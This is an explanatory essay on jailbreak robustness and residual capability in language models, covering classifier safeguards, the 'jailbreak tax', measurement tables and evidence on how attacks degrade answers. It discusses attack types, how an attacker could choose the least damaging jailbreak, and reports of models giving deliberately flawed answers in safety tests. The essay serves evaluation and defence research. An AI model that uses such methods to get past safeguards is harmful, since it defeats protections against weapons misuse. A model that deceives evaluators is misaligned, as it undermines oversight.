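# Adversarial robustness and the harm a jailbroken model can cause

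## What robustness and residual capability mean, and how each is measured

Adversarial robustness is an AI system's ability to keep working as its developers intended when someone is deliberately trying to make it fail. For language models, the term mostly concerns safeguards, which are measures developers take to prevent a model from helping with dangerous tasks such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a model's *robustness* is how hard they are to get past. A model's *residual capability*, which is separate from its robustness, is what it can still do once someone has got past its safeguards.

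The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, describes tests on two leading models released six months apart. Testers got both models to answer requests about biological misuse. One took an expert ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public, while the other took more than seven hours and a new attack. These times measure the models' robustness, but not their residual capability, which is how much each could help an attacker once jailbroken.

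The hours each attack took do not show how much useful help the attacker got. If the two models were equally able and answered equally well, the second attacker spent some forty times as long to get the same help. If the second attack was so convoluted that the model lost track of the question, the attacker got less help despite the extra time. And if the second model was more capable, the attacker may have got more dangerous help for the extra hours. The institute cautions that compliance in these tests may not indicate risk, because it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

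### Safeguards and jailbreaks

*Refusal training* teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers also put safeguards around the model, such as a *classifier*, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the kind built at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language, had a model generate examples of each, and trained two classifiers on the examples. One checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer as the main model produces it and can cut it off midway.

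Further testing found attacks that disguise the text so that neither the prompt nor the answer looks harmful when read alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced a classifier that reads the two together. The paper also shows why residual capability could depend on the type of safeguard. An attacker who faces a classifier as well as refusal training has to not only change how the model responds but also hide the exchange from the classifier, and the disguise can make the exchange harder for the model to interpret.

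A single forbidden answer rarely helps an attacker much, because a weapons project raises many questions. Evaluators therefore look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Their thresholds vary. Sharma and colleagues asked attackers for answers to ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Cunningham and colleagues used eight. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a ranking by the research organisation FAR.AI, requires success on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains.

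Sharma and colleagues write that a universal jailbreak in effect turns a model into a version of itself without safeguards. This is a convenient way to think about the worst case, but it assumes that the model's residual capability, meaning what it can still do after the attack, is the same as its original capability. A jailbroken model can comply with every request and still give worse answers than it would have without the attack.

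### Three measures of robustness

The most common measure is the success rate, which is the share of responses that a judge, now usually another language model, marks as a success for the attacker. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Adding the classifiers raised the share of attempts the system refused from 14% to over 95%, so the success rate fell from about 86% to under 5%.

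Such a figure holds only for the attacks in the set. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that maintains standard tests, points out that a developer can also train a system to recognise the form of known jailbreaks and reject them even when the request inside is harmless. That lowers the success rate without showing that the system can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, add that a model can respond to the same prompt in many ways, so a model that refuses in one sampled response may have been just as likely to give one of many harmful answers.

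Timing how long experts take to jailbreak a model is a harder test, because they can adapt their attacks. The ten minutes and seven hours in the institute's case are examples of this measure. Cunningham and colleagues invited outside testers to attack successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Against the older version, the testers found four jailbreaks that answered all eight target questions in sufficient detail, after an average of 27 hours each. Against the version that reads prompt and answer together, they found one, after 100 hours. The testers reported their own hours, and the two systems did not receive equal effort, so Cunningham and colleagues also divided the number of serious vulnerabilities by the number of queries. The older system had 13 in 695,000 queries and the newer had 2 in 226,000, roughly half the rate. These counts are so small that one more discovery would have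 noticeably changed the comparison.

Models' robustness can be compared by the average amount an attacker must spend to find a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues estimated this cost by running 1,000 random combinations of mostly public techniques against several companies' flagship models. Where the search found no universal jailbreak, they calculated a statistical lower bound instead. The cost differed more than a hundredfold between models. The study left out automated searches that adjust an attack to the target's responses. These cost more to run but can be especially effective against the best-defended models, so a high cost in this ranking indicates resistance to fixed attacks.

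### Why compliance is not quality

None of the three measures covers what happens after the model complies. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) reworded an arithmetic problem about a worker's cargo earnings to be about drug trafficking, so that the model refused it. When a jailbreak got past the refusal, the model reasoned in detail but arrived at a difference of 7 kilograms, where the right answer was 20. Someone counting refusals would record this as a complete success for the attacker. The researchers found no clear correlation, across the attacks they tried, between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how much it reduced accuracy.

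Some evaluators partly measure the quality of responses. Sharma and colleagues grade each response against a list of details that a good answer would contain, and compare the result with that of a model without safeguards. Both they and Cunningham and colleagues treat a response as harmful once it reaches half the unrestricted model's score, so an answer with half the detail counts the same as one with all of it. A detailed answer can also be wrong. The people who checked the automated grading for Timm and colleagues were experienced attackers rather than chemists or biologists. For the most technical requests, they asked whether a response was specific enough for an expert to assess its accuracy, not whether it was accurate.

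Such grading lacks questions with known answers and an unrestricted baseline, a measure of how well the same model does without safeguards. Known answers matter because few people can tell a working weapon design from one that only looks plausible, and an AI judge may lack the expertise too. Without the baseline, nobody can tell whether the jailbreak made an answer worse or the model could not have given a better one. The natural baseline is a *helpful-only model*, a version without refusal training, but developers seldom give outsiders access to one.

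Researchers avoid both problems by using harmless questions. Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, jailbroke them, and compared the answers with those of the original model. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrapped ordinary science questions in jailbreaks, without first making the models refuse them, and compared the scores with those of the same model asked plainly. Both approaches rely on the assumption, which Zhu and colleagues state openly, that the performance loss on harmless questions carries over to harmful ones.

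### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić and colleagues named the loss the *jailbreak tax*, the share of a model's normal performance that disappears when someone jailbreaks it:

jailbreak tax = (baseline score − jailbroken score) / baseline score

A tax of zero means the attacker gets the model's full capability. Zhu and colleagues use the same formula but call it "relative degradation". For example, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they found that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 64.6% when asked plainly and 39.1% on average under 28 jailbreaks. Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model running with maximum reasoning, fell from 92.4% to 87.3%.

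- Haiku 4.5: (64.6 − 39.1) / 64.6 = 25.5 / 64.6 = 39.5%
- Opus 4.6: (92.4 − 87.3) / 92.4 = 5.1 / 92.4 = 5.5%

The tax is relative to each model's own baseline, so it does not rank models by what an attacker can get out of them. The jailbroken score matters more to an attacker choosing between models. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scores well above Haiku 4.5 without a jailbreak, and would have to lose 30% of its performance before the two were level.

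The tax on a single model also varies by attack. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on the same questions under two attacks that break up the request and disguise the answer. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other, so the taxes were 56% and 34%. An average over 28 jailbreaks doesn't show such differences, which matter because an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works well.

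Multiple-choice tests also understate severe capability loss, because a model can score points by guessing. GPQA Diamond offers four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. If a jailbreak reduced Haiku 4.5 to guessing, the formula would give a tax of 61%, even though no useful capability would remain.

Studies also differ in how they treat refusals. Nikolić and colleagues score the jailbroken model only on the questions it answered, to separate answer quality from attack strength. Zhu and colleagues divide correct answers by all questions, so a refusal counts as an error. If a model refused often, the second method would give a higher tax for the same answer quality.

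### Conditional harm and expected harm

The tax describes a model after a jailbreak has worked. *Conditional harm* is the harm to be expected given that a jailbreak has succeeded. *Expected harm* also takes account of how likely that is:

expected harm = chance that a jailbreak succeeds × conditional harm

Expected harm per attempt and expected harm per successful jailbreak can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose attackers break model A half the time and do 10 units of harm with each success, while they break model B once in a hundred tries and do 100 units. Expected harm per attempt is 5 units for A and 1 for B. Model B is therefore safer to release, at least if both models face the same number of attempts, even though a successful jailbreak of it does more harm. A company needs the per-attempt figure to decide whether to release a model, and the per-jailbreak figure to plan for a failure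 of its safeguards.

Robustness affects an attacker's chance of success, but the hours and dollars an attack takes do not convert directly into a probability. Seven hours of expert work will deter a casual user but hardly delay an organised group. The chance also changes once an attack becomes public. The weaker model in the institute's case took only ten minutes to jailbreak because someone had already found the weakness. A universal jailbreak that took 100 hours to develop could be just as quick for the next person to copy until the developer fixes the weakness it exploits.

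Conditional harm depends on *uplift* as well as residual capability. Uplift is how much further a person gets with the model than with the other tools available. The UK AI Security Institute measured it by having people without a scientific background write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those using advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. Sharma and colleagues argue that uplift is significant only if non-experts can rely on the answers, since they usually cannot check them, and get detailed help with nearly every step. A small loss of capability can therefore reduce harm a good deal if the errors fall on steps a novice cannot check, but hardly at all if they fall elsewhere. There is no reason to expect a 5.5% loss on an exam to reduce harm by 5.5%.

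### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

The claim that robust models are more dangerous once broken, or less dangerous, can refer to either of two comparisons. The first is between weak and strong safeguards on the same model, as when Sharma and colleagues ran the same attacks with and without classifiers. For residual capability, this comparison tests whether the more elaborate attack needed to beat the stronger safeguard leaves the attacker with a worse model.

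The other comparison is between a robust model and a different, fragile one, which usually differ in ability as well as in safeguards. In the worked example above, Anthropic guards Opus 4.6 with its classifiers and had not given Haiku 4.5 the same protection, and Opus 4.6 also kept more of its ability. Zhu and colleagues applied the same jailbreaks to both models, and most of those jailbreaks do not defeat the current classifiers. The results differ mainly because Opus 4.6 copes better with convoluted prompts, so they do not show that the protection preserved its ability.

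Published tests sometimes vary robustness and residual capability together. When Cunningham and colleagues compared their older and newer classifiers, the older ones guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the newer ones Claude Opus 4. They argue that this hardly affects the result, because the classifier largely determines how hard the system is to break. That is reasonable for counting successful jailbreaks, but not for measuring residual capability, because an attacker who broke the newer system would also get access to a different model. The institute also compared two different models, so the fortyfold difference in effort does not show which attacker gained more.

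There are four competing views of what an attacker gains from a successful jailbreak. The first is that jailbreaks tend to make the model's answers worse. The second is that the most capable models now keep nearly all of their ability under attack, so nobody should count on worse answers. The third is that the outcome depends on the kind of defence, because some defences only block access to dangerous knowledge while others try to keep it out of the model. The fourth is that a jailbreak should be judged against what the attacker could have got from a less protected model or without any model.

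## The case that a jailbreak spoils the answers it obtains

An attacker who wants dangerous help from a well-guarded model usually has to change the request, for example by encoding it, setting it inside a role play or rewording it. Working from the changed version, the model may misread the question, lose track of it among the other instructions, or answer a slightly different one. On this view, the changes that get an attacker an answer also tend to make the answer worse, so a success rate based only on compliance overstates the danger.

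The argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that many of the answers counted as successes would be useless to an attacker, which researchers can check by reading the answers closely. The second is that the jailbreak made those answers bad, and far fewer studies have the baseline needed to show that.

### Empty jailbreaks

The problem came to light when an attempt to reproduce a published result failed. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time, and had printed the start of a response that seemed to give instructions for a bomb. In *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack and read the full responses. Most were vague or incoherent, and those about explosives contained nothing anyone could act on.

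They responded by building StrongREJECT, a test with 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, including illegal goods, violence and disinformation. The major companies' models refuse every prompt. Each has an answer that a person with internet access could write within an hour. This makes the responses easy to check, but it also makes the prompts much easier than the technical questions a weapons project would raise.

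The test's grader is a language model that decides whether a response is a refusal and then rates how specific and how convincing it is. Both ratings run from 1 to 5, rescaled to between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A fairly specific answer (0.75) that is not very convincing (0.25) scores 0.5, while an incoherent one scores 0, the same as a refusal. To check the grader, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses. The grader's scores averaged 0.01 higher than theirs. Scores from a simple search for refusal phrases, which earlier papers had used to count successes, averaged 0.48 higher.

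The researchers then tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. On GPT-4o, only two had an average score above 0.5. A low score can mean that the model refused or that it answered badly, so the researchers tried to remove refusal as a factor in two further experiments.

Researchers ran two experiments to test whether jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. In the first, they gave jailbroken prompts to Dolphin, an open model whose makers had trained it to stop refusing. Dolphin would have answered without a jailbreak, so if a jailbreak lowered its score, the jailbreak must have made the answers worse. In the second, they applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that made guarded models most willing to answer tended to lower the quality of the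 answers most.

This is good evidence that some jailbreaks damage a model's ability, but weaker evidence that the effective ones do. Souly and colleagues counted a model as willing if its response contained no refusal phrase, so a jailbreak that merely confused the model into producing gibberish would appear to have made it more willing. In the GPT-4o experiment, the model may also have refused harmless questions because the text around them looked like an attack, which would lower its exam score without any loss of ability.

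### Measuring the loss with known answers

Nikolić and colleagues used harmless questions with known answers: 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 school arithmetic problems and a set of harder competition problems. They made models refuse these in three ways:

- They put an instruction to refuse the topic in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Llama 3.1 70B then refused more than 99% of the arithmetic problems.
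- They fine-tuned models, which means training them further, on examples of refusals. The same Llama model then refused 95.5% of the problems.
- They had GPT-4o reword arithmetic problems to be about subjects such as weapons or trafficking, while keeping the numbers and the logic. Claude 3.5 Haiku, with only the safeguards its developer had given it, refused 92.8% of these. The researchers called this set EvilMath.

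EvilMath comes closest to real conditions because the refusals come from a company's own safety training. But rewording a problem can also make it harder or garble it. The researchers therefore also reworded each problem to be about harmless but equally odd things, such as unicorns and magic potions. They used this set, UnicornMath, as the baseline and kept an EvilMath problem only if the model could solve its UnicornMath version.

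The control was necessary because rewording the problems itself lowered accuracy. Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of the original arithmetic problems but only 52.0% of the reworded ones in UnicornMath. If the researchers had compared jailbroken answers with performance on the original problems, they would have blamed the jailbreak for this loss.

They tested eight attacks, and the losses on Llama 3.1 70B ranged from nothing to almost everything. These results are for the version that refused because of its system prompt:

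| Kind of attack | Loss of accuracy when the model answered |
|---|---|
| Counter-instruction in the system prompt | None on biology or arithmetic |
| Fine-tuning that reverses the refusal | Little |
| Long prompt full of example answers | Little, but it got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions |
| Automated search for text that triggers compliance (two attacks) | For one of them, far less on arithmetic than a rewriting attack with a similar success rate |
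| Translation into another language | More than 40% on the hardest competition problems |
| Repeated rewriting by another language model (two attacks) | Up to 91% on arithmetic, and more than 40% and 80% on the hardest competition problems |

The largest loss of accuracy in the study was 92%. The original Llama model solved 93.9% of the arithmetic problems, so after a loss that large it was right on only about 8% of the problems it answered. An attacker relying on those answers would be wrong more than nine times in ten, even though the model had stopped refusing.

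The loss of accuracy was much smaller on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both rewriting attacks got it to answer more than 99% of the EvilMath problems, and its accuracy fell by at most 26%, which is still substantial. The headline figure of 92% comes from an open model to which the researchers had added the refusal themselves. The 26% figure is a better guide to the effect on a commercial model of the time, although it comes from one small model and one kind of question.

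The large losses came from the attacks, not from damage done by making the models refuse. When a system prompt made the models refuse, the counter-instruction restored full accuracy. A smaller Llama model fine-tuned to refuse mathematics scored 84.6% on questions about the humanities and social sciences, compared with 83.6% before the fine-tuning. The losses were about as large on the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, though later work on other models found that the loss shrinks as models improve.

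### Why a disguise might make answers worse

The simplest explanation is that the attack changes the question. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retested 11 published jailbreaks on 12 models, counting an attack as successful only if the response fully answered the original request. Several did much worse than their inventors had reported. Most of these restate a request, break it into parts or revise it repeatedly, and the final version often no longer matched what the attacker first asked. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request about stealing sensitive information that became a request about ordinary theft. The model may answer the new question well, but the attacker doesn't get what they wanted.

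When a jailbreak encodes a question, the model may fail to decode it. Zhu and colleagues read transcripts of three Claude models answering encoded science questions and found that successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.79). Claude Opus 4.5 could read several encodings that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. This suggests that Haiku lost much of its accuracy in decoding the questions, before it reasoned about the science.

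A model that recovers the question might still reason less well. Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling a complex jailbreak uses some of the capacity the model needs for multi-step reasoning, and that small errors then build up across steps. Even a small drop in accuracy per step could have a large effect. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but at 95% per step, that falls to about 60%. Zhu and colleagues did not test this mechanism, so we can't tell from their results how much of the loss it explains.

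The disguise can also become the main subject of the response. The attacks that Liu and colleagues studied often surrounded the request with a story or a coding task. Even when the model interpreted the request correctly, its answer tended to focus on the story or coding task and address the request only briefly and vaguely.

A more capable model will decode more reliably and have more capacity to spare, so losses from these causes should shrink. It will not necessarily do better when the attack has changed the question, because the prompt may no longer specify what the attacker wanted. The model can correct for this only if it can infer the original request from what remains.

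### False and unusable answers

Studies that directly examine jailbroken answers have found that many are worthless. An early one, *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024), concluded that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations, in which the model made up content that was wrong or would not work. Later studies have tried to measure how common this is.

Liu and colleagues ran five attacks on four models, using 200 harmful requests, and had five graduate students judge the responses. The students judged 11% of attempts successful, averaged over the 20 combinations of attack and model. With a widely used grader based on GPT-4, the average was 39%. The students' results differed most from those of a method that only looks for refusal phrases. For one attack that encodes the request, this method counted 91% of attempts on GPT-4o mini as successful, while the students counted 5%.

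The researchers also built a grader that compares each response with a list of points a good answer should cover and sorts failures into refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers and incorrect answers. Responses often failed because they were unhelpful, typically too vague to use, and few failed because they were factually wrong. However, the grader could have missed errors that a specialist would notice, because the lists came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model that may not have been able to produce the right answers.

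Huang and colleagues took 330 responses from GPT-4o mini that contained no refusal and had people label each one. A response counted as a success only if it showed an understanding of the request and answered it completely. Their results imply that 73 of the 330 (22%) met this standard. One existing grader identified nearly all of these 73, but fewer than a quarter of the responses it marked as successes met the standard.

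Neither study checked facts against outside sources. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, did this with a grader that splits an answer into steps, searches the web for evidence on each step, and checks whether the steps come in a workable order. They applied it to 245 multi-step answers that four existing collections had labelled as successful jailbreaks. The grader rejected 58 of them, or 24%, but the share varied greatly between collections:

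| Collection | Answers labelled successful | Share the new grader rejected |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 51.0% |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 34.7% |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 22.1% |
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 0% |

The samples are small, and a rejection only means that the new grader disagreed with the original label. Wu and colleagues also found in a spot check that their grader could be too lenient, accepting instructions that were correct but left out the details someone would need to carry them out. The range from 0% to 51% suggests that the amount of overstatement depends heavily on how carefully the original researchers labelled their data.

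Some answers may be deliberately wrong. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some leading models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but contains subtle errors or would be harmless in practice. More capable models are better at this. Wu and colleagues used 154 such answers to test methods for grading jailbreaks. Five existing methods marked between 57% and 96% of the answers as successful jailbreaks, and Wu and colleagues' own method marked 42%. These false answers protect the public only while the attacker believes them. They are also a form of refusal, so a different jailbreak might get the correct answer out of the same model.

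Graders have trouble with such answers partly because they respond to tone. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, wrote harmful answers based on real criminal knowledge, then replaced all the facts with false ones but kept the menacing language. They tried five sets of grading instructions on four language models. GPT-4o graded between 60% and 100% of the falsified answers as successful jailbreaks, depending on the instructions.

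These studies show that success rates from older graders are often too high, but they don't support a single correction for all of them. A strict grader can also miss real successes. Huang and colleagues found that StrongREJECT's grader recognised only 26% of the complete answers in their set, while in Wu and colleagues' test it accepted 96% of the deliberately false answers. The two teams used different language models to apply the same scoring rules, which alone can change the results. When Huang and colleagues switched to GPT-5.1, a more capable model, the grader recognised none of the real successes.

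These studies also don't show that the jailbreak made the answers bad, because the model may have lacked the knowledge to answer well in the first place. Yan and colleagues tested this by asking models about drug production, explosives and firearms, and financial fraud without a jailbreak. They asked each multiple-choice question three times, with the options in a different order each time. GPT-4o and three other models chose the right answer all three times for about half the questions, and at least once for more than 80%. On open-ended questions, the models' answers contained less than 30% of the expected key terms on average.

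A model with such gaps in its knowledge would give an attacker many wrong answers even if its developers removed every safeguard. But the results are for models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may have fewer gaps. The researchers also took much of the answer key from underground manuals and forums, which can be wrong too. And an answer that uses different words from the source scores lower on recall, even if it would work.

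A jailbroken model is less dangerous when its answers are poor, whether the jailbreak made them worse or the model never had the knowledge. If the jailbreak made them worse, a safeguard that forces attackers to disguise their requests more heavily could protect the public even when attackers get past it. But if the model never had the knowledge, the protection comes from the model's limits and will disappear when the developer releases a more knowledgeable one.

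### The attacker can choose

The main objection to this view comes from the same studies that support it. In the experiments by Nikolić and colleagues, some attacks removed most of the model's accuracy while others removed almost none. An attacker can therefore look for a jailbreak that gets past the safeguard and leaves the model's ability intact.

Souly and colleagues found that most of their 37 jailbreaks scored poorly on average. But when they took the highest-scoring jailbreak for each prompt, the average rose to between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1 on all three models. Different jailbreaks failed on different prompts, so an attacker who could try them all would nearly always get an answer that the grader rated as specific and convincing.

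This probably overstates what a real attacker would gain. The grader does not check whether an answer is true, and an attacker would have to recognise the best of the 37 answers in order to choose it. A novice asking how to carry out an unfamiliar procedure may well choose the most confident answer instead of the most accurate one.

Choosing a single jailbreak in advance is easier. An attacker can compare jailbreaks on harmless questions with known answers, as researchers do, and use the one that reduces accuracy the least. The result may not carry over perfectly to harmful questions, but the comparison doesn't require expertise in the dangerous subject.

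The choice also depends on the task. Souly and colleagues rated one of the repeated-rewriting attacks among the most effective they tested, but the same attack caused the largest losses in Nikolić and colleagues' tests. The two sets of tests measure different things. An arithmetic answer is wrong if the rewriting has altered one number, whereas a request for disinformation can be heavily reworded and still produce something convincing. An attack that is useless for precise calculation could therefore be good enough for writing propaganda.

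A reasonable reply to the objection is that the attacks that degrade answers least may not be available. Of the three attacks in the table above that did little damage, two are special cases. The counter-instruction works because the researchers had put the instruction to refuse in the system prompt, whereas commercial models are trained to refuse. Fine-tuning requires either a copy of the model or a service that lets customers train it. The third attack, the long prompt of examples, rarely got the model to answer biology questions. On this evidence alone, someone attacking a well-guarded commercial model might have had to accept a substantial loss in answer quality.

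Later evidence makes it harder to rely on jailbreaks to spoil a model's answers. Zhu and colleagues tested an automated attack that gets past Anthropic's deployed classifiers and found that the company's strongest model in the study lost only about 2% of its performance. They advise developers not to count on a meaningful loss of ability when assessing risk.

For a determined attacker, then, the average loss over a set of attacks is the wrong figure. It describes someone who picks a jailbreak at random, and it changes whenever researchers add another clumsy attack to the set, even though the best attack remains as good as before. The relevant figure is the smallest loss the attacker can get away with:

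attacker's jailbreak tax = lowest tax among the jailbreaks that work and that the attacker can use

Suppose that five jailbreaks get past a model's safeguards, with taxes (the share of the model's capability that is lost) of 5%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 95%. An attacker who has compared them will use the first and lose 5%, so the average tax of 50% overstates this attacker's loss. If the developer blocks the other four, the average falls to 5%, which makes the model look more dangerous even though the attacker still loses 5%. If the developer blocks only the first, the attacker's tax rises to 30%.

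An average across jailbreaks can still help estimate the harm from casual users, who tend to copy whatever jailbreak they come across. It should give more weight to the most widely used ones. To rely on spoiled answers against skilled attackers, a developer has to show that the safeguards stop every jailbreak that only slightly degrades the model's answers, including unpublished ones.

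## The case that jailbroken frontier models keep most of their ability

An attacker who can choose among jailbreaks will look for one that leaves the model's ability intact. Some researchers think this search is getting easier, because the most capable models now answer nearly as well under most jailbreaks as they do without one. Their main evidence is an experiment that Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026. An earlier experiment on Meta's Llama models found no such improvement, and nobody has yet run the test that would show why the results differ.

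### How the experiment worked

Zhu and colleagues collected 28 jailbreaks. Twenty came from experienced attackers, through either Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses, or organisations that test AI systems by attacking them. The other eight were already public. Nineteen of the 28 encode the request, and the rest use methods such as role play, planted instructions or text found by automated search.

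The researchers applied each jailbreak to multiple-choice questions from five tests:

- GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions
- WMDP Bio, questions on biosecurity knowledge
- VCT Text, the text-only questions from a virology test
- ProtocolQA, questions about laboratory protocols
- CloningScenarios, long problems about planning DNA cloning

The questions cover biology and related science because many of the jailbreaks were developed to get past safeguards against biological weapons misuse. The questions are harmless, so the scores mainly measure how much the jailbreak's disguise lowers the model's performance.

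The researchers tested five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Under the standard set-up, Opus 4.6 scored well below Anthropic's published results, so they also ran it with maximum thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

The score for each combination of model, test and jailbreak was the best from ten ways of asking the question. Some prompts were direct requests for the answer, while others included instructions to reason step by step, criticise the first answer or decode the text first. The baseline score without a jailbreak was also the best of ten.

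This choice matters because a clumsy prompt can make a jailbroken model look weaker than it is. No prompting strategy was best in more than 20.2% of the 840 combinations, and using only one would have understated the retained ability by several percentage points for most jailbreaks. Haiku 4.5 most often did best when asked directly, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking most often did best when the prompt told it to decode first. Asking only directly would therefore have missed part of the stronger model's advantage.

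Keeping the best of ten scores also rewards luck, but the baseline benefits too, so much of this effect should cancel out. A more practical problem is that a model that decodes the question before answering writes it out in plain text, where an output classifier could catch it. Such a classifier might force attackers to give up the strategy that works best on the strongest models.

### What the models lost

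The table gives each model's accuracy in percent, first without a jailbreak and then averaged over all 28 jailbreaks. The last row is the mean jailbreak tax across the five tests. Zhu and colleagues report this mean for Haiku 4.5 and for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, and the other four means are calculated from their scores.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
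|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6 → 39.1 | 70.2 → 51.4 | 74.2 → 56.6 | 83.3 → 68.5 | 85.9 → 70.9 | 92.4 → 87.3 |
| WMDP Bio | 82.2 → 55.1 | 85.5 → 73.8 | 86.4 → 77.8 | 88.5 → 82.4 | 88.7 → 83.5 | 89.9 → 87.8 |
| VCT Text | 47.9 → 32.7 | 58.3 → 38.6 | 61.5 → 48.8 | 71.9 → 63.8 | 70.8 → 62.4 | 71.9 → 67.4 |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7 → 37.5 | 62.0 → 51.1 | 62.0 → 55.0 | 68.5 → 64.5 | 67.6 → 64.6 | 66.7 → 66.7 |
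| CloningScenarios | 57.6 → 39.7 | 63.6 → 44.7 | 66.7 → 48.4 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 97.0 → 73.2 |
| Mean loss | 33.1% | 24.3% | 18.6% | 11.8% | 11.4% | 7.7% |

The mean loss falls at every step from left to right. With maximum thinking, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests, by 13.1 points on GPQA Diamond and 1.4 points on WMDP Bio. An attacker would therefore get better answers from the jailbroken Opus than an ordinary user would from Sonnet 4.5.

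Part of that lead comes from the thinking setting, which Sonnet 4.5 did not have. In the standard set-up, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored below Sonnet 4.5 on three of the five tests. The comparison still applies to an attacker who can turn on maximum thinking, but it doesn't show that a jailbroken model always outperforms its predecessors.

CloningScenarios is the clear exception to the trend. Maximum thinking raised Opus 4.6's baseline score from 75.8% to 97.0%, but its jailbroken score rose only from 62.7% to 73.2%. The tax therefore rose from 17% to 25%, even though the attacker got more correct answers. Without this test, the model's mean loss would be about 3.5%. The CloningScenarios scores all fit a test of only 33 questions, each worth about three percentage points, so the exact size of the exception is uncertain.

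The averages also combine jailbreaks that had very different effects. When Zhu and colleagues ranked the jailbreaks by how much they reduced each model's performance, the losses stayed low for part of the list and then rose steeply. The rise came later for more capable models. On four of the five tests, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost almost no performance under nearly all the jailbreaks, though a few elaborate encodings remained hard for every model.

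### Correcting for guesses

Guessing alone earns about 25% on a four-option test, so the usual formula understates severe losses. Subtracting that 25% from the baseline gives the share of above-chance performance that the jailbreak removed:

loss above chance = (baseline score − jailbroken score) / (baseline score − 25)

Zhu and colleagues do not make this correction. The last column below is a separate calculation from their average scores on GPQA Diamond.

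| Model | Loss by the usual formula | Loss above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 39.5% | 64.4% |
| Sonnet 4 | 26.8% | 41.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 23.7% | 35.8% |
| Opus 4.5 | 17.8% | 25.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.5% | 24.6% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 5.5% | 7.6% |

Haiku 4.5 lost about 64% of its above-chance performance, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost about 8%. On WMDP Bio, which also has four options, correcting for chance raises Haiku's loss from 33% to 47% and Opus's from 2% to 3%. The usual formula therefore understates the damage to weak models much more than to strong ones, and the correction makes the trend steeper.

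The corrected figures are accurate only if a model guesses on every question it can't otherwise answer. A model that refuses, or gives an answer the grader cannot read, scores zero on that question instead of the 25% that guessing would average. If Haiku often did either, 64% would overstate how much of its knowledge the jailbreaks made inaccessible.

### Why stronger models lose less

Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the trend to stronger models decoding requests that weaker ones cannot. In their transcripts, successful decoding had a correlation of 0.793 with accuracy, so differences in decoding could account for roughly 63% (the square of 0.793) of the variation in accuracy.

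Some correlation was almost inevitable, because a model that cannot decode a question can only guess the answer. A generally better model would also be better at both decoding and science, even if neither skill affected the other. But other results also fit the explanation. Haiku lost between 30% and 39% on every test, as expected if it often failed at decoding before it reached the science. Telling models to decode first helped the strongest ones most, presumably because they could follow the instruction.

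Across the 28 jailbreaks, the loss of ability also rose with the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) that a jailbreak added to the prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.69. How unusual the text looked made no clear difference after the researchers controlled for length. Length may help explain the result on CloningScenarios, where the questions are long and the median jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens. On the other tests, the median was never much above 2,200.

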